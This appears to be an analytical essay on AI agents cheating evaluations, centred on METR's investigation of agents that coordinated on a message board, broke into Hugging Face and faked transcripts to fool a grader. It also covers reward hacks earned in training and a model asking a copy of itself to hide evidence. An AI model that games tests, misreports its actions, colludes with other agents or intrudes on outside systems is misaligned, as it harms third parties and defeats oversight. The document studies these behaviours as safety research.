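METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

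Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its result. This took some planning, because the early submissions were useful only for what they revealed. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Both strategies exploited the test without changing how the grader works, much like sweeping dirt under the sofa instead of cleaning it up.

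Models that can do longer tasks still cheat, but it is harder to tell whether that ability makes cheating more likely. Transformer notes that, with cheating scored as failure, Sol's horizon is about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6 and shorter than that of Claude Mythos. The model that cheated most was therefore not the most capable one. The three models also had different training, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

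METR finds the openness of Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

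In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to obtain a secret piece of data called the *flag*. Under the instructions, an agent had to use one particular weakness and would fail if it got the flag any other way.

Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness didn't lead to the flag. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

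METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. One of the METR staff was Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story about Alex.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read what it wrote and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

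The agents gave themselves names, set up mailboxes, and agreed on words for claiming a job or vetoing someone else's plan. An agent with a large computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. The system didn't always work well; one agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent.

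About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on Sol. On 11 July they got their own code running on the company's servers, and later copied private data. Early the next day, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

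The message board also makes a rare behaviour more dangerous. If one agent in 4,000 thinks of a way to tamper, the damage stays small when the agents are really isolated, but through the board the idea could reach hundreds of others within hours.

### Answers or the scorer

Early reports described the attack as a search for test answers. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents wanted solutions from Hugging Face's datasets and might not even have thought of this as cheating. OpenAI also says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

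METR concluded instead that the agents were looking for a way to fool the model that scored them. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so most no longer needed to steal it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring model would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

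METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
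| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for around 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for roughly 30. METR found the two motives hard to separate and didn't have time to check this sorting closely. OpenAI's description therefore fits something that most of the agents wanted, though it probably wasn't the main goal for most of them.

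OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the scorer the agents feared did not exist. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

### How far they planned

The agents could have submitted their calculated flags at once, but because they expected the scorer to detect the cheating, many kept working for days on a safer way to cheat. Their choice resembles the one between a clumsy, immediate attempt to seize control and a prepared takeover.

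This doesn't show that the agents were patient, meaning that they had a high discount factor. An agent on an impossible task could expect no reward from honest work. Its score came only once, at the end, so it lost nothing by using up its budget first. Even a small chance of fooling the scorer therefore made preparation worthwhile.

Some agents weighed the odds explicitly. One had the idea of leaving behind a script that would send the board information about the scorer after the agent's run ended. Shortly before submitting, it considered a bolder version that might also have helped it pass. It was more than 90% confident that its calculated flag would work anyway. It gave the trick a less than 5% chance of helping and a more than 20% chance of ruining its submission, and it deleted the script.

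The agents' planning was much weaker when it involved people. They put great effort into deceiving an imaginary scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they thought about hiding from humans. They did evade automatic security checks, mostly when a check blocked their next move. After Hugging Face cut off access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

If the agents' only goal was to pass the current task, they had little reason to plan for how people would respond, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

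OpenAI reports that agents could become more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and when they used more *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text that make up their chain of thought. This is only indirect evidence about planning, because an agent that reasons for longer can plan more but also has more time to come across the board by accident. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give better and worse planners the same time and opportunities.

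### What training had rewarded

Some of what the agents did in July had precedents in training. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that some of their cheating had earned reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly, and received a positive reward.

In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent searched its environment, found that it could take full control of the machine, and changed the time that way, which also earned reward. MONA is designed to avoid reinforcing multi-step hacks of this kind.

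Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in May, while the research model was in training. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

This history makes it harder to attribute the attack to foresight alone. Ordinary reinforcement could have taught the model to look for workarounds whenever a task seemed blocked, and its ability to plan then made the habit far more effective. The same history could also have taught it to care about the score. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so the only evidence on this comes from OpenAI.

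### Was it wireheading?

The agents in ExploitGym probably weren't wireheading in the strict sense, which requires an agent to take control of its own reward. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to evaluate what its models could do, and the scorer in an evaluation need not have any connection to the reward that trains a model. If OpenAI didn't use the results for training, a faked pass would have made the recorded score wrong without reinforcing any behavior.

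However, several of their plans were the same kind of act as wireheading. METR says the agents mainly tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, to falsify the transcripts, and to interfere with the grading. The first two would have given the scorer a false picture to judge, like taping a photograph over the robot's lens. The third is closer to seizing the reward button. METR's reading of the motive brings the incident closer to wireheading than OpenAI's does, because stealing solutions would only have been exploiting a test.

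At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contain faked records of what an agent did. All the fakes METR found were small tests, and it saw no sign that by 13 July the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer.

The agent that copied the library, by contrast, received real training reward, but it did so by submitting a stolen answer to a grader that worked as designed. Africa and Ting gave their self-grading models control of the training reward, whereas the agents in July sought control on their own, over something that may not have been their reward.

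### What held them back, and what didn't

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's early suggestion that they may not have seen it as cheating. Some also asked whether it was ethical. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using stolen credentials.

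In a third case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed, although both were working with a system that agents had broken into.

Such cases were rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. One explained its decision in its chain of thought: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

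If the agents' goals formed a weighted sum like Tomasik's, concern for outsiders had a small weight. That weight was enough to keep the agents from sending an email or deleting someone's machines, which they could easily do without, but rarely enough to make them give up the attack.

In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. The models may therefore have learned to respect limits, but mainly when reminded. A model whose only goal was a grader's approval might improve just as much, because the instructions indicate what people will approve of.

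Concern for other agents had a much more visible effect. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment. Other agents urged it to, and it agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

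That agent, like many of the volunteers, believed that the scorer would fail it anyway, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to make it. METR also noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes that they generalized from this training. In this case, a goal other than reward made the attack larger.

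### What the reasoning leaves open

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that are easy to confuse. An AI might want a high reward in the current episode, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want people to deploy it regardless of its reward. An agent with any of these motives could try to pass ExploitGym. The third seems least likely here, because an agent that wanted to be deployed would have had good reason to worry about what people might discover.

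More reasoning doesn't always make a model's motive clearer. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one contributor describes a model that speculates at length about what each test is for and what the testers want it to believe they want. The contributor concludes that nobody can tell what the model's motive is, because its reasoning fits nearly any interpretation.

The agents on the message board were fairly open in their chains of thought. They aimed to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found no sign that they aimed to falsify their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models never learned to conceal things in them.

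A greater problem is that METR left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because the transcripts were so long. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies, but isn't confident it would have caught them.

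Researchers can learn more by changing what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. In one example from OpenAI's account of that work, a model reasons that it should give an even number, disregards the user's request and answers 4. A similar test could show whether the research model that led the attack would stop cheating if it believed that graders reward honesty. METR could not run one because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.
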